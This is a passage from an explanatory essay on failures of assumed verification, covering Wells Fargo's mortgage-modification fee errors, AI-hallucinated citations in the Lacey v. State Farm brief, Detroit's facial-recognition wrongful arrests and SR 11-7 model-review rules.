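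RSM and BDO were independent of the bank, and Smith confirmed that they had no conflicts of interest. But RSM worked from evidence that the internal group gave it, and BDO reviewed a subset of the same evidence. A wrong fee in that evidence would have reached both firms unchanged, so their re-testing added less than two independent checks would have.

The 5% pass mark would also have hidden the problem, because the bank could have 24 wrong refusals in a sample of 493 and still pass. If the CFPB's 3,200 accounts were spread evenly from 2011 to April 2018 and each had one wrong refusal, there were about 110 wrong refusals a quarter. That would have exceeded 5% of refusals only if the bank refused fewer than 2,200 modifications in the quarter. With 11,000 refusals, a typical sample would have contained about five wrong ones, and the bank would have passed.

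A 5% tolerance makes sense for scattered slips, such as a mistyped income, but much less for a formula, because one file with a wrongly computed fee shows that others have the same fault. In this respect the error was easier to find than the constructed lender's doubled risks, which no one could have detected from a single file. One careful recalculation from an invoice might have been more useful than thousands of hours of testing in which testers assumed the fee was correct.

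Two other measures could miss these wrongful refusals, though their names might have reassured a reader. One tested only fees that the bank had collected from borrowers, and the bank said it never collected the inflated ones. The other tested for foreclosure sales made in error, by checking matters such as whether the borrower was in a trial plan or protected by bankruptcy. A borrower whom the bank had wrongly refused a modification would not have been in a trial plan, so her foreclosure could count as correct. Wells Fargo passed both measures in late 2012 and in both quarters of 2015 that Smith reported on.

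### What regulators found and what plaintiffs alleged

Much of this history comes from regulators' findings and plaintiffs' claims. The bank consented to the CFPB's order and the OCC's penalty without admitting or denying the findings, and the plaintiffs' claims never went to trial.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| Formula errors overstated the fees, and some qualified borrowers got no offer | CFPB finding; the bank's own filings agree |
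| The bank knew of the problem in late 2013 and judged it harmless | CFPB finding |
| The tool added the limit to the fees incurred | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| Employees reported the error to senior management in August 2013 | Plaintiffs' allegation |
| The bank hid the error from the OCC | Plaintiffs' allegation |

Schrag and colleagues allege that the bank discovered the error in October 2015 and kept it secret, probably to avoid a larger penalty. In May 2016, seven directors signed the agreement for the $70 million penalty. Schrag and colleagues argue that the directors either did not know of the fee error or chose to mislead the OCC. The plaintiffs in the second lawsuit also allege concealment but date the discovery to August 2013, which is much closer to the CFPB's finding.

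The CFPB's account allows a more innocent explanation for the early silence. Wells Fargo may have thought the error harmed nobody, which would have given it less reason to report it. It is unclear whether anyone at the bank still thought so in October 2015. If senior people knew that borrowers had lost their homes and hid it, the failure was not assumed verification, and a named reviewer would have helped only if she could report outside the bank.

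In *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let borrowers sue as a group only for breach of contract. He refused a group claim for emotional distress because the facts would differ too much from one borrower to another. He later approved the settlements as fair. Neither the order nor the approval decided whether the bank had behaved badly.

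In September 2021, the OCC fined the bank $250 million. It found that weak controls and insufficient independent oversight had kept the bank from detecting, preventing and quantifying wrong modification decisions in time, as reported in RegReport's *Wells Fargo fined $250 million over loss mitigation deficiencies* (2021). The finding covers the bank's modification decisions in general, not just the fee formula. The chief executive, Charlie Scharf, acknowledged "significant, longstanding deficiencies", according to Inman's *Wells Fargo fined over mortgage loan modification practices* (2021).

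### Confirming that the repair worked

According to the CFPB, someone reviewed the fee error in 2013 and drew the wrong conclusion. The order does not describe that review, but the bank could have checked directly whether the error had done harm. It could have taken past refusals, replaced each fee with the correct one from the invoices and HAMP's limits, and rerun the test. It would then have known that it owed an offer to every borrower whose refusal became an approval.

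The correction needed a separate test. The related errors that survived until 2018 concerned the maximum fees allowed, and someone who checks only the formula can miss errors of that kind. Suppose the repaired tool correctly uses the smaller of a borrower's fees and the limit, but has the limit as $5,000 when it is really $3,000. For a borrower with $4,500 of fees, the tool would count all $4,500. Only a comparison with HAMP's own limit would reveal the mistake.

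Schrag and colleagues point out that the government offered servicers free software for the eligibility test, and argue that Wells Fargo should have used it. The bank could also have run it alongside its own tool and investigated every case where the results differed. The comparison would have helped only if someone had entered the fees from the invoices instead of copying them from the bank's tool.

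The developer who makes a repair is poorly placed to confirm that it works, because he will tend to test it against the same understanding of the rule that he used to write it. Someone else needed to check this repair. That person needed access to the invoices and the limits, and the authority to hold foreclosures until the recalculation was finished. The check also needed a set date, because colleagues who hear that the bank has corrected an error have good reason to stop looking for it. More than four years after the bank discovered the problem, it discovered that the repair had failed.

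Hernandez lost her condominium during those years. If someone had recomputed the past refusals in 2013 or 2014, the bank could have offered her a trial modification while she still owned it.

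## A court brief that two law firms filed and neither checked

The public records on Earnest and Wells Fargo contain little about what each person thought the others had checked. The record is fuller for *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance lawsuit in a California federal court. In April 2025, three lawyers in the case had to explain under oath how false citations got into their brief.

Jacquelyn Lacey accused State Farm of acting in bad faith over an insurance claim. She wanted internal notes that the insurer was withholding as privileged because they involved its lawyers. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to handle part of the case on its behalf. He told both sides to file short briefs on whether he should inspect the notes himself.

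Two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial that would start the day the brief was due. To save time, he researched the question with Google's Gemini and two legal AI tools, CoCounsel and one from the legal database Westlaw. He emailed an outline with case citations to a partner and an associate at K&L Gates. He didn't mention the tools, and they didn't ask where the citations came from. The associate drafted the brief from the outline and his own research, and Ellis George filed it on April 14.

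About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist, according to the ABA Journal's *Sanctions imposed for 'collective debacle' involving AI hallucinations and 2 firms*. (A "hallucination" is a false statement that an AI tool makes up.) Some of the nine only had the wrong page number. Copeland said he could not tell whether a tool had made the errors or he had made them while copying, but Wilner attributed them to the tools.

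### What each lawyer thought the others had done

| Lawyer | What he checked before filing | Who he thought would check the outline's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Ellis George | None of the citations | The people drafting the brief |
| Associate, K&L Gates | The cases he had found himself | Copeland, before sending the outline |
| Partner, K&L Gates | The general argument | Whoever finalised and filed the brief |

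The associate thought the citations had been checked before the drafting, Copeland thought they were checked during it, and the partner thought they would be checked afterwards. One email comparing these beliefs would have shown that they could not all be right. Instead, the day before the deadline, Copeland told K&L Gates that his firm would take responsibility for finalising and filing the brief. The partner "presumed, but did not specifically confirm", that this included checking the citations.

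All three were facing sanctions when they wrote this, and an honest mix-up was the best explanation they could offer. But each admitted a failure of his own, their accounts were consistent, and Wilner said he had no reason to doubt them. A court record is unlikely to contain a much clearer example of assumed verification.

The associate had looked up on Westlaw every case he found himself and confirmed that it supported his point. He did not check the cases in the outline because he had once worked at Ellis George and trusted its standards. That trust would have been more reasonable if Copeland had found the cases by reading them, because he would then have known that they existed. An AI tool can produce a case name, volume and page number for a case that does not exist, and the citation looks just like a real one.

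Copeland therefore removed K&L Gates's best reason to check the outline by not mentioning the AI tools. The firm blocked its lawyers from using AI tools without training, and neither of its lawyers on the brief had access. These restrictions did not help when AI-generated research arrived from another firm. The associate would probably have looked up the cases if Copeland had labelled the outline as containing AI-generated research, though he conceded that he should have looked them up anyway.

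Even a small check would probably have revealed a problem. Nine of the 27 citations were wrong, so a person who looked up five at random would have had an 89% chance of finding at least one error. The chance of finding at least one of the two invented cases was only about 34%, so a spot check could have shown that the brief needed a full check but could not have replaced one.

### Why the corrected brief was still wrong

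Wilner looked up several of the cases on the afternoon he received the brief. He could not find one of them, *Booth v. Allstate*. Another, *National Steel Products*, was real but did not contain the passage the lawyers had quoted. At about four o'clock he emailed the lawyers to ask about these two citations.

Two hours later the lawyers filed a corrected brief. They had replaced *Booth* with another case and the false quotation with a real sentence from *National Steel Products*. The associate thanked Wilner and told him the two references had been "inadvertently included". About half a dozen errors remained. Wilner had not asked about the other invented case, *Davis v. City of Santa Ana*, so it apparently stayed in the brief.

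The lawyers had in effect relied on Wilner to check their citations, although he had looked up only some of the cases. The K&L Gates partner said it was obvious by then that any citation check had been faulty, but he was confident that only the two citations were affected. He thought problems with formatting and uploading the brief had probably caused the errors.

The two errors were evidence that the brief contained more. Suppose Wilner had looked up six citations, a hypothetical number, and found two wrong. If those six were typical, about a third of the other 21, or seven more, would also be wrong. The associate confirmed that the replacements were accurate, but nobody checked the rest of the brief. Wells Fargo's correction of its fee formula also left related errors in place.

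The next day, Wilner ordered either Copeland or the K&L Gates partner to review every citation and quotation personally and swear to the result by noon on April 18. Both men and the associate did so, and they found the errors they had missed. Their success is weak evidence that naming a reviewer works, because the lawyers now knew that the brief was faulty and that they might be penalized for it.

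The three reviews were not independent checks either. Copeland compared his findings with his colleagues', and their lists of errors are almost identical. All three gave page 477 for the sentence in *National Steel Products* that Wilner had found on page 483.

### Who paid

Wilner struck every version of the brief, denied Lacey's request for access to documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. Of this, $26,100 covered his own work on the problem and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal fees.

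Wilner found that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He gave three grounds: the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the citations, and the second filing, which still did not disclose the use of AI. He thought the last was perhaps the worst. The firms argued that their legal points were correct and that State Farm had suffered no harm. Wilner replied that the brief had misled him. He had found the cases persuasive and had almost relied on them in an order.

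He did not penalize any individual, because he considered the lawyers' admissions full and sincere and the episode a "collective debacle". That seems fair to the associate, who could easily have become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. But Lacey, whom Wilner described as clearly not at fault, lost her motion. Wilner also did not require either firm to make anyone responsible for checking citations. Some judges have since gone further. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer who had filed unchecked AI citations to create "clear procedures" at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).

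### Why the signature did not produce a check

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure already made the lawyer who signed the brief responsible for checking it. A lawyer who signs and files a brief certifies that existing law supports its legal arguments, or that there is a serious case for changing the law. The certification covers the lawyer's own knowledge and belief, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

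Copeland's typed signature is on both the first brief and the final correction, so the brief had a named output reviewer. He didn't check it, although he was the most senior lawyer on the team, was the only one who knew about the AI tools, and had read his state bar's guidance on their risks.

One reason is that Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry without listing what the signer must do. A busy senior lawyer can believe that his colleagues have looked up the cases, consider that enough inquiry, and sign the brief on that assumption.

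A signature also looks the same whether the signer has read every case or none, as with the loan officers' signatures on the hypothetical lender's 8,000 files. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in the National Law Review, describes a New York lawsuit in which a lawyer let other people use his court login to file papers he had not written or reviewed. One set of papers had his typed signature and still contained an AI tool's offer of "a revised and more coherent version of the text".

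Colleagues who do not sign a document may also feel less responsible for it. K&L Gates argued that it deserved no sanction, partly because it had neither signed nor filed the brief. Both points were true, but its associate had written the draft.

Penalties come only after someone outside the firm notices an error, and judges differ on how much fault they require. Daily Voice's *AI Backfires* reported that in September 2025 a New Jersey magistrate judge fined a lawyer $3,000 for certifying a filing without adequately checking its citations, which the judge called negligent. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a New York trademark case, Judge Failla held that she could punish a lawyer on her own initiative only for acting in bad faith. She found that the lawyer in this case had done so, and entered judgment against his client. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in one of his briefs did not exist.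 The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reported that he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself.

Failla added that he would have broken Rule 11 anyway by "submitting cases without reading them". She applied an appeals court's rule that lawyers must read and confirm the authorities they rely on, which is much more specific than "reasonable inquiry". Carolyn Caietti, a California state judge, quoted a standard that also specifies who must do this. No filing should contain a citation that the attorney responsible for submitting the filing "has not personally read and verified".

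Under that wording, Copeland could not have relied on the drafters. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* describes Caietti's case, where the first correction was also poor. The defence lawyers removed two of the cases, left other problems and called the mistakes "clerical errors". It is unclear whether lawyers working under the stricter wording check more citations, since judges usually quote it after something has gone wrong.

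### Two judges who withdrew their orders

Wilner caught the false cases before he relied on them. In the summer of 2025, two other federal judges issued orders containing errors from their own staff's use of AI. The errors included misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and invented quotations from defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

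| | Julien Neals, New Jersey | Henry Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Opinion in a shareholder lawsuit, June 30 | Temporary restraining order, July 20 |
| Who used AI | A law school intern, with ChatGPT | A law clerk, with Perplexity |
| Who raised the errors | A defence lawyer | The defendants |
| Main changes | A written ban on generative AI and a stricter review policy | Review by a second clerk, with every cited case printed and attached |

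Neals (2025) and Wingate (2025) wrote letters explaining the orders after Senator Charles Grassley asked about them. Both said that drafts normally went through several levels of review, including a citation check, and that an early draft had gone onto the public docket without that review. Neither said who had posted the draft or what that person believed. That person may have assumed that a colleague had finished the review, or may have uploaded the wrong file. Grassley's office was less forgiving in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, which describes the orders as ones "that the judges approved".

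If the letters are accurate, nothing stopped a draft from going out before the reviewers in these chambers saw it. They never had a chance to find the errors, so more careful reviewers would have made no difference.

Neals had already banned generative AI verbally, but the intern ignored him and the law school's own policy and told nobody. His written ban is harder to misunderstand, but a draft could still contain AI text without the reviewer knowing, so reviewers need to check the citations anyway.

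Wingate's requirement to print the cases is probably more useful. A clerk cannot print a case that does not exist, so an invented citation leaves a gap in the attachments. Unlike a signature, the attachments are visible evidence of a check. Someone still has to read the printed cases to find a false quotation, and someone has to refuse to docket an order that arrives without the attachments.

National guidance leaves more undecided. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts, described interim guidance it sent them on July 31, after both mistaken orders. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and it holds both the users and those who approve the use accountable for the work. In a judge's chambers, those may be two people, and each could expect the other to look up the cases. The guidance recommends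 only that users consider disclosing their use of AI. As of October 2025, the committee responsible for the civil rules, including Rule 11, had no proposal on AI before it.

### Firms that had already assigned the check

Some law firms had written policies on who must verify AI output, and their lawyers still filed false citations. Sanders, a New York lawyer, worked at a firm that required lawyers to personally review and confirm the results of any AI tools they used. He admitted to an appeals court that he had broken the policy and negligently failed to verify the citations, Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reported. He could not remember which tool he had used. In what appears to be the same case, the court fined the lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026).

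By Sanders's account, he knew the check was his responsibility and didn't do it, so this was not assumed verification. A firm of about 440 lawyers had a similar policy, which required anyone using AI to "meticulously review" its output. The firm had dropped an earlier requirement that its IT department and leaders approve such use. According to Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the lawyer who drafted the faulty filing had published on the dangers of unverified AI, so she already knew the risk.

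Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American law firms, required its lawyers to complete two training modules on AI and instructed them in its office manual to "trust nothing and verify everything". It also had a separate policy for reviewing legal citations. In April 2026 the firm nevertheless filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy case with false citations, including one to a case that did not exist. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026).

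A partner, Andrew Dietderich, wrote to the judge that the firm's lawyers had not followed its AI policies and that the citation review had also missed the errors. He attached about 40 corrections to the motion and related papers, some for ordinary human mistakes, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). His explanation leaves open whether the citation reviewers relied on the drafters to "verify everything" or looked up the cases but did it badly.

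These cases don't show how often such policies succeed, because judges never see the invented cases that firms catch before filing. But they make it hard to believe that a written assignment is enough, even without the experiments on whether accountability makes people check more carefully. A firm could learn more from its own records if it required the checker to attach each cited case, as Wingate now does, and counted the drafts that came back with a case missing.

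## Facial recognition matches passed from analysts to detectives

A detective can't check a facial recognition match as quickly as a lawyer can check whether a cited case exists, because the match is only an opinion that two photographs show the same face. The detective has to investigate the person, and in Detroit that step failed at least three times.

Police usually begin with a still from a security camera, called the probe image. Software compares the face with a database of photographs, such as mug shots, and returns the most similar ones in ranked order. An analyst compares these candidates with the probe by eye and picks one or none. If the analyst picks one, the detective receives it as an "investigative lead" and may show a witness a photo line-up that includes that person. If the witness picks the same person, the detective can ask a prosecutor and a magistrate to approve an arrest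 warrant.

The software leaves much of the choice to the analyst. Jennifer Coulson, an image examiner for the Michigan State Police, described her work in *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), a transcript from the files of the American Civil Liberties Union. Her system searched state photographs and returned either 243 candidates or none. With a very clear probe image, the person was usually among the first 25. With a poor one, she would go through as many as 150, comparing eyes, noses, mouths and ears. If the culprit's photograph isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, but the top ones still look like the culprit.

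The ranking may influence the analyst too. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of how police use facial recognition, cites a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with a print near the top of a computer's list.

The analyst and the detective can each rely on the other to check the match. Coulson objected when a lawyer said that her search had "identified" someone, and a spokeswoman for Coulson's agency told the Post that the agency relies on investigators to corroborate every lead. An analyst who expects an investigation can send the detective a face that she isn't certain is a match. The detective knows that a trained examiner chose this face from hundreds, and may think that the match needs only a witness's agreement.

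### Robert Williams, arrested in 2020

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. In March 2019 Coulson searched for the man's face and picked Robert Williams, whose photograph came from an expired driving licence. Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours, according to Open Casebook's *Excerpts from the Amended Complaint in Williams v. City of Detroit*.

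The state police report had a warning in bold capitals at the top that the match was a lead, not probable cause, which is the standard of evidence for an arrest. Detroit police nevertheless wrote in a report that facial recognition "came back with a hit", according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

Williams sued, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that detectives took no statements from people who had been in the store and collected no fingerprints or DNA. It also alleges that Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit during the theft. Instead of checking where Williams had been, the detective put his current licence photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security consultant for Shinola.

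According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the consultant was not in the store during the theft. Someone who had seen the thief only on video could at best repeat Coulson's comparison, with less training. The city settled without admitting liability, so no court decided whether these allegations were true.

### Porcha Woodruff, arrested in 2023

Detroit had no policy on facial recognition when Coulson ran her search. It adopted one in September 2019, four months before officers arrested Williams. Under the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2019), an examiner who found a lead had to corroborate it with at least one other examiner and a supervisor, and all of them had to sign. This requirement resembles the EU's two-person rule for some biometric identifications. The department's August 2023 revision, *Facial Recognition Policy* (2023), kept it, so it was in force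 when police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, and the analysts appear to have followed it.

The case began when a man reported being carjacked at gunpoint after spending part of the day with a woman he had just met. The next day, a gas station's camera recorded a woman returning his phone. Nathan Howell, a Detroit analyst, searched for her face, got 73 candidates and narrowed them to Woodruff. The account below comes from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), which ended Woodruff's lawsuit against the detective in charge.

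| Person | Part in the arrest | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Picked Woodruff | Likeness between photographs |
| Second analyst and a manager | Confirmed the pick | Apparently the same likeness |
| Detective who prepared the line-up | Included Woodruff | The match |
| Victim | Picked Woodruff | Likeness to the woman he remembered |
| Detective in charge | Requested a warrant | The victim's choice and Woodruff's criminal record |
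| Captain, prosecutor and magistrate | Approved the warrant | The detective's request |

As far as the ruling shows, none of these nine people found out where Woodruff had been on the day of the carjacking or what she currently looked like. The photograph in the line-up was eight years old. The detective in charge realised she had the wrong person as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

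The detective already had some evidence that pointed away from Woodruff. Her criminal record listed a tattoo, apparently on her upper right arm, and the detective had seen no tattoo in the video. The judge, Judith Levy, thought there could be many reasons for the discrepancy, such as the tattoo being too small to see. She acknowledged that leaving the discrepancy out of the warrant request may have been negligent.

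Police had another lead from a man they had arrested driving the stolen car. He looked at an image of the woman, called her Trinidad and said they were Facebook friends. The victim had given police the same name. The ruling doesn't mention anyone looking for her among the man's Facebook friends, which would have checked the match against a different source of evidence.

### What the second analyst and the manager confirmed

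The department later described its policy as including "three independent sign offs", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). But in the ACLU's *Deposition Duces Tecum of Nathan Howell* (2023), taken two months after the search for Woodruff, Howell explained that an analyst chooses a candidate, a second analyst reviews that choice, and a supervisor then approves it. The sign-offs were not independent, because the second analyst started with the first one's answer. Someone who received all 73 candidates without knowing which one Howell had picked might have picked another woman or nobody.

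It is also unclear how carefully anyone compared the faces. The 2019 policy required a report on how the examiner reached the conclusion, but Levy found no evidence of how Howell narrowed 73 candidates to one. The still was low quality, and a hat hid the woman's forehead, eyebrows and hairline. Howell testified that a hat makes a result less reliable, but that race and skin tone do not. However, the Post reports that in federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men.

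Even three excellent comparisons would have established only that Woodruff looked like the woman in the video. The Post reported a case in Miami in which even a correct match did not establish guilt. Police arrested Jason Vernau in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque, and he really was the man in the bank's video. But he had been cashing a legitimate $1,500 cheque, and the bank's investigator had sent police the wrong clip. He spent three days in jail. A second analyst could not have caught the error by studying his face, but the time of the transaction would have revealed it.

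In Woodruff's case, the detective who finally saw the error could not undo it. She told a superior, who had her question Woodruff anyway. The detective says she tried to reach the prosecutor's office but got no answer. She then told the magistrate, who replied that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff, who testified that she had contractions in custody, left on bond that evening and went to hospital. The detective says she told the prosecutor about the mistake the next morning. Ten days later, a different prosecutor told the court he had no information about it. The charges remained until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

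### Why the line-up did not confirm the match

A line-up can be useful when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as finding him with the stolen car. If he is innocent, he will resemble the culprit only by chance, and a witness who guesses among six photographs will pick him one time in six. A witness who picks him therefore gives the police new evidence.

After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because he resembles the culprit. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness errors, told the Post, "Of course they're going to pick him." Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness would pick the real culprit seven times out of ten and a close double six times out of ten. The pick is then almost no evidence of which of the two is in the photograph, and even an honest, careful witness can choose an innocent person.

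Detroit's police chief made the same point after Woodruff sued, comparing such a line-up to one that includes "a suspect's twin", according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. The article reports that the line-up contained the photograph that the software had matched. The court found that it contained a different photograph of Woodruff, but that would have helped little, since someone who looks like the culprit still does in another photograph.

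The victim in Woodruff's case said that he had spent hours with the woman and was sure of his choice. He had also told police that she might have drugged him. His choice depended on the same resemblance as the confirmations by the two analysts and the manager, so if one was wrong, the others were likely to be wrong too. Someone reading the file could still see his choice as a fourth confirmation.

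The two other known Detroit cases followed a similar course. Police arrested Michael Oliver in July 2019 after facial recognition matched him to a distorted still, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*. ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* attributes every known wrongful arrest of this kind in the city to line-ups based on a face match.

The ACLU also made this argument to Levy, in a brief as an outside party. She called its points about the technology's limits compelling but did not rule on the argument, because Woodruff's side had declined to adopt it. In August 2025, she ruled for the detective on the remaining arguments, though she called the arrest "troubling for many reasons". According to Insurance Journal (2025), Woodruff's lawyer said that investigators should have looked further and that he planned to appeal.

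Woodruff had argued that a fifteen-minute drive to her house would have cleared her. Levy found that a detective who knew of no evidence of innocence had no legal duty to investigate further. She distinguished an earlier case in which an officer had known of such evidence and ignored it. On that reasoning, an officer has more legal protection if she never looks for evidence of innocence than if she finds it and ignores it.

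### The police reply that a match is only a lead

Police departments reply that they treat a match as a lead and never as proof. There is some support for this, since the warnings exist and the detective in Woodruff's case said she requested the warrant because of the victim's choice and Woodruff's criminal record. Leads can also work as intended. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used facial recognition along with phone locations and social media posts, and the Post counts more than 1,200 convictions.

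The files often show police starting to treat a lead as fact as they pass it along. In her warrant request, the detective used Woodruff's name when describing what the woman in the video had done. The Post found one police report that called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a warning and made the arrest anyway, according to the ACLU of Maryland.

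The Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that led to arrests. Records from 17 of the 40 had too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the matches. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting them to the crime, usually against their own policies.

The 15 departments are 65% of the 23 that shared usable records but only 20% of the 75, and those 23 may not be typical. The Post counted departments, so one that made a single arrest without independent evidence counts the same as one that made dozens. The figures therefore don't give the share of matches that police fail to corroborate. An arrest without independent evidence also isn't necessarily wrong. Police in Florence, Kentucky, made four such arrests. One of the people pleaded guilty, and the other three cases were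 still pending.

The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests and thought these were probably a small sample. All eight cases were dismissed. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists more, including cases from as late as August 2025.

Christopher Gatlin was one of the Post's eight cases. Police near St. Louis arrested him in 2021 over the beating of a security guard. A hood and a surgical mask partly hid the face in the probe image. The guard had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. He first pointed to another man's photograph, and a detective prompted him until he chose Gatlin's. The complaint mentioned only that Gatlin "has been identified". Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

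Gatlin's lawyer eventually got the body-camera video of the line-up, and a judge who watched it threw out the identification. When asked whether he believed the line-up had been a reliable way to identify a suspect, the lead detective answered, "I do not."

### What Detroit agreed to change

White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit paid Williams $300,000. The city also agreed to new rules, which are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). Several address specific faults in the earlier cases.

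| New rule | Earlier fault |
|---|---|
| No line-up unless a supervisor confirms reliable evidence besides the match | Woodruff was in the line-up because of the match |
| Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a line-up | The consultant in Williams's case had not |
| Photographs must date from around the time of the crime | Woodruff's was eight years old |
| No one who knows which person is the suspect may be present for a photo line-up | The detective in charge attended Woodruff's |
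| No arrest or warrant request based only on a match and a line-up | Police had little else against Woodruff |

The analyst's report must now list anything in the probe image that makes the match less reliable, and give the number of other photographs of the matched person in the database. If the database has six photographs of someone and only one resembles the culprit, the resemblance may come from the lighting or the angle. The detective must attach the report to any warrant request.

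The detective needs written approval from two commanding officers before an arrest. The department also had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a face match, and had to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the department may not weaken the new protections before then.

If officers had followed these rules in 2023, the victim would not have seen Woodruff's photograph in a line-up. But the 2019 policy already required detectives to continue with a "thorough and comprehensive investigation" after a match, and officers could lose their jobs for violating it. The new rules are more likely to work because they specify when a detective must stop and who must approve the next step.

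The approval form could still allow mistakes. It has boxes for further evidence, including DNA, fingerprints, phone records and "witness statements". Under the new rules, a line-up identification cannot be the only additional evidence, but a hurried commander might see a tick beside "witness statements" and not ask what the witness had said. The form also has no box for evidence that the suspect is innocent. A detective who had visited Woodruff and seen that she was pregnant would have had to record that under "Other".

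## Bank rules that name a model's reviewer, and JPMorgan's failed review in 2012

Detroit wrote its strictest rules on face matches after police had arrested the wrong people. US banks, by contrast, already had detailed guidance on who reviews a model when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. A review group inside the bank had approved a faulty model that understated the risk of those trades. It was a statistical model run in spreadsheets, not AI.

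The Federal Reserve (the US central bank) and the OCC issued the guidance in 2011 as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7. It applied to every banking organisation that the Federal Reserve supervised, in proportion to the organisation's size and use of models, according to the San Francisco Fed's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The agencies replaced it in April 2026.

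### Who did what under SR 11-7

| Role | Main duty |
|---|---|
| Developer | Build, test and document the model |
| Model owner, in the business unit | Answer for the model's use and performance, and make sure that someone has validated it |
| Validator | Test the model without having built it, used it or acquired a stake in the result |
| Risk-control staff | Manage the validation and restrict the model's use if necessary |
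| Internal auditor | Find out whether the others have done their work properly |

The auditor was not supposed to repeat the validator's tests. That saves work, but an auditor can then confirm that a validation took place on time without noticing that it left something out. SR 11-7 partly dealt with this by having auditors judge whether the validators were objective, competent and senior enough to report bad news.

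It also called for each bank to keep an inventory of its models, listing who was responsible for developing and validating each one and the dates of completed and planned validations. Any variation that needed its own validation had to be listed separately, which would have exposed the constructed lender's unvalidated second version.

### The three conditions of effective challenge

Under SR 11-7, effective challenge, or critical review that can get a model changed, depended on three conditions: incentives, competence and influence.

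A reviewer has the right incentives if she gains nothing from approving the model. Separating her from the developers helps, and so does basing her pay on the quality of her reviews. Independence matters for this reason, but SR 11-7 called it "not an end in itself". Developers could do some of the validation if an independent person reviewed that work critically and did more of her own.

Competence meant technical skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence meant explicit authority, standing within the bank and support from senior managers. According to SR 11-7, a bank could demonstrate a validator's influence by pointing to models it had changed because of her work. Such changes are better evidence than an organisation chart, since a bank can give someone the authority to reject models and then make it very hard for her to use it.

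Model users were a weaker source of challenge. They know the business and may notice a strange result, but SR 11-7 warned that they are less likely to question one that benefits them.

The validator assessed whether the model's design made sense, monitored the model while the bank used it, and compared its outputs with what later happened. Monitoring included checking that the data were still accurate, the code was still correct, and the bank logged every code change. SR 11-7 singled out spreadsheets as "particularly prone to model risk".

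The comparison with outcomes is a pooled review. SR 11-7 noted that some of these tests measure how well a model ranks cases and others measure its calibration, so one test is rarely enough. When a bank adjusted a model, it was supposed to test the old and new versions side by side against actual results. If a validator lacked the data for a necessary test, the bank had to tell senior managers and users, and find other ways to limit the risk.

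### The trading office's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. One trader became known as the London Whale because of the size of his trades. The fullest accounts of what went wrong are two reports from 2013, one by a task force of the bank's managers and the other, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

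The bank limited the office's risk partly through a measure called value at risk, or VaR. A daily VaR of $100 million at the 95% level means the portfolio should lose more than $100 million on only about one day in 20. In January 2012 the portfolio's VaR rose so much that the whole bank exceeded its limit.

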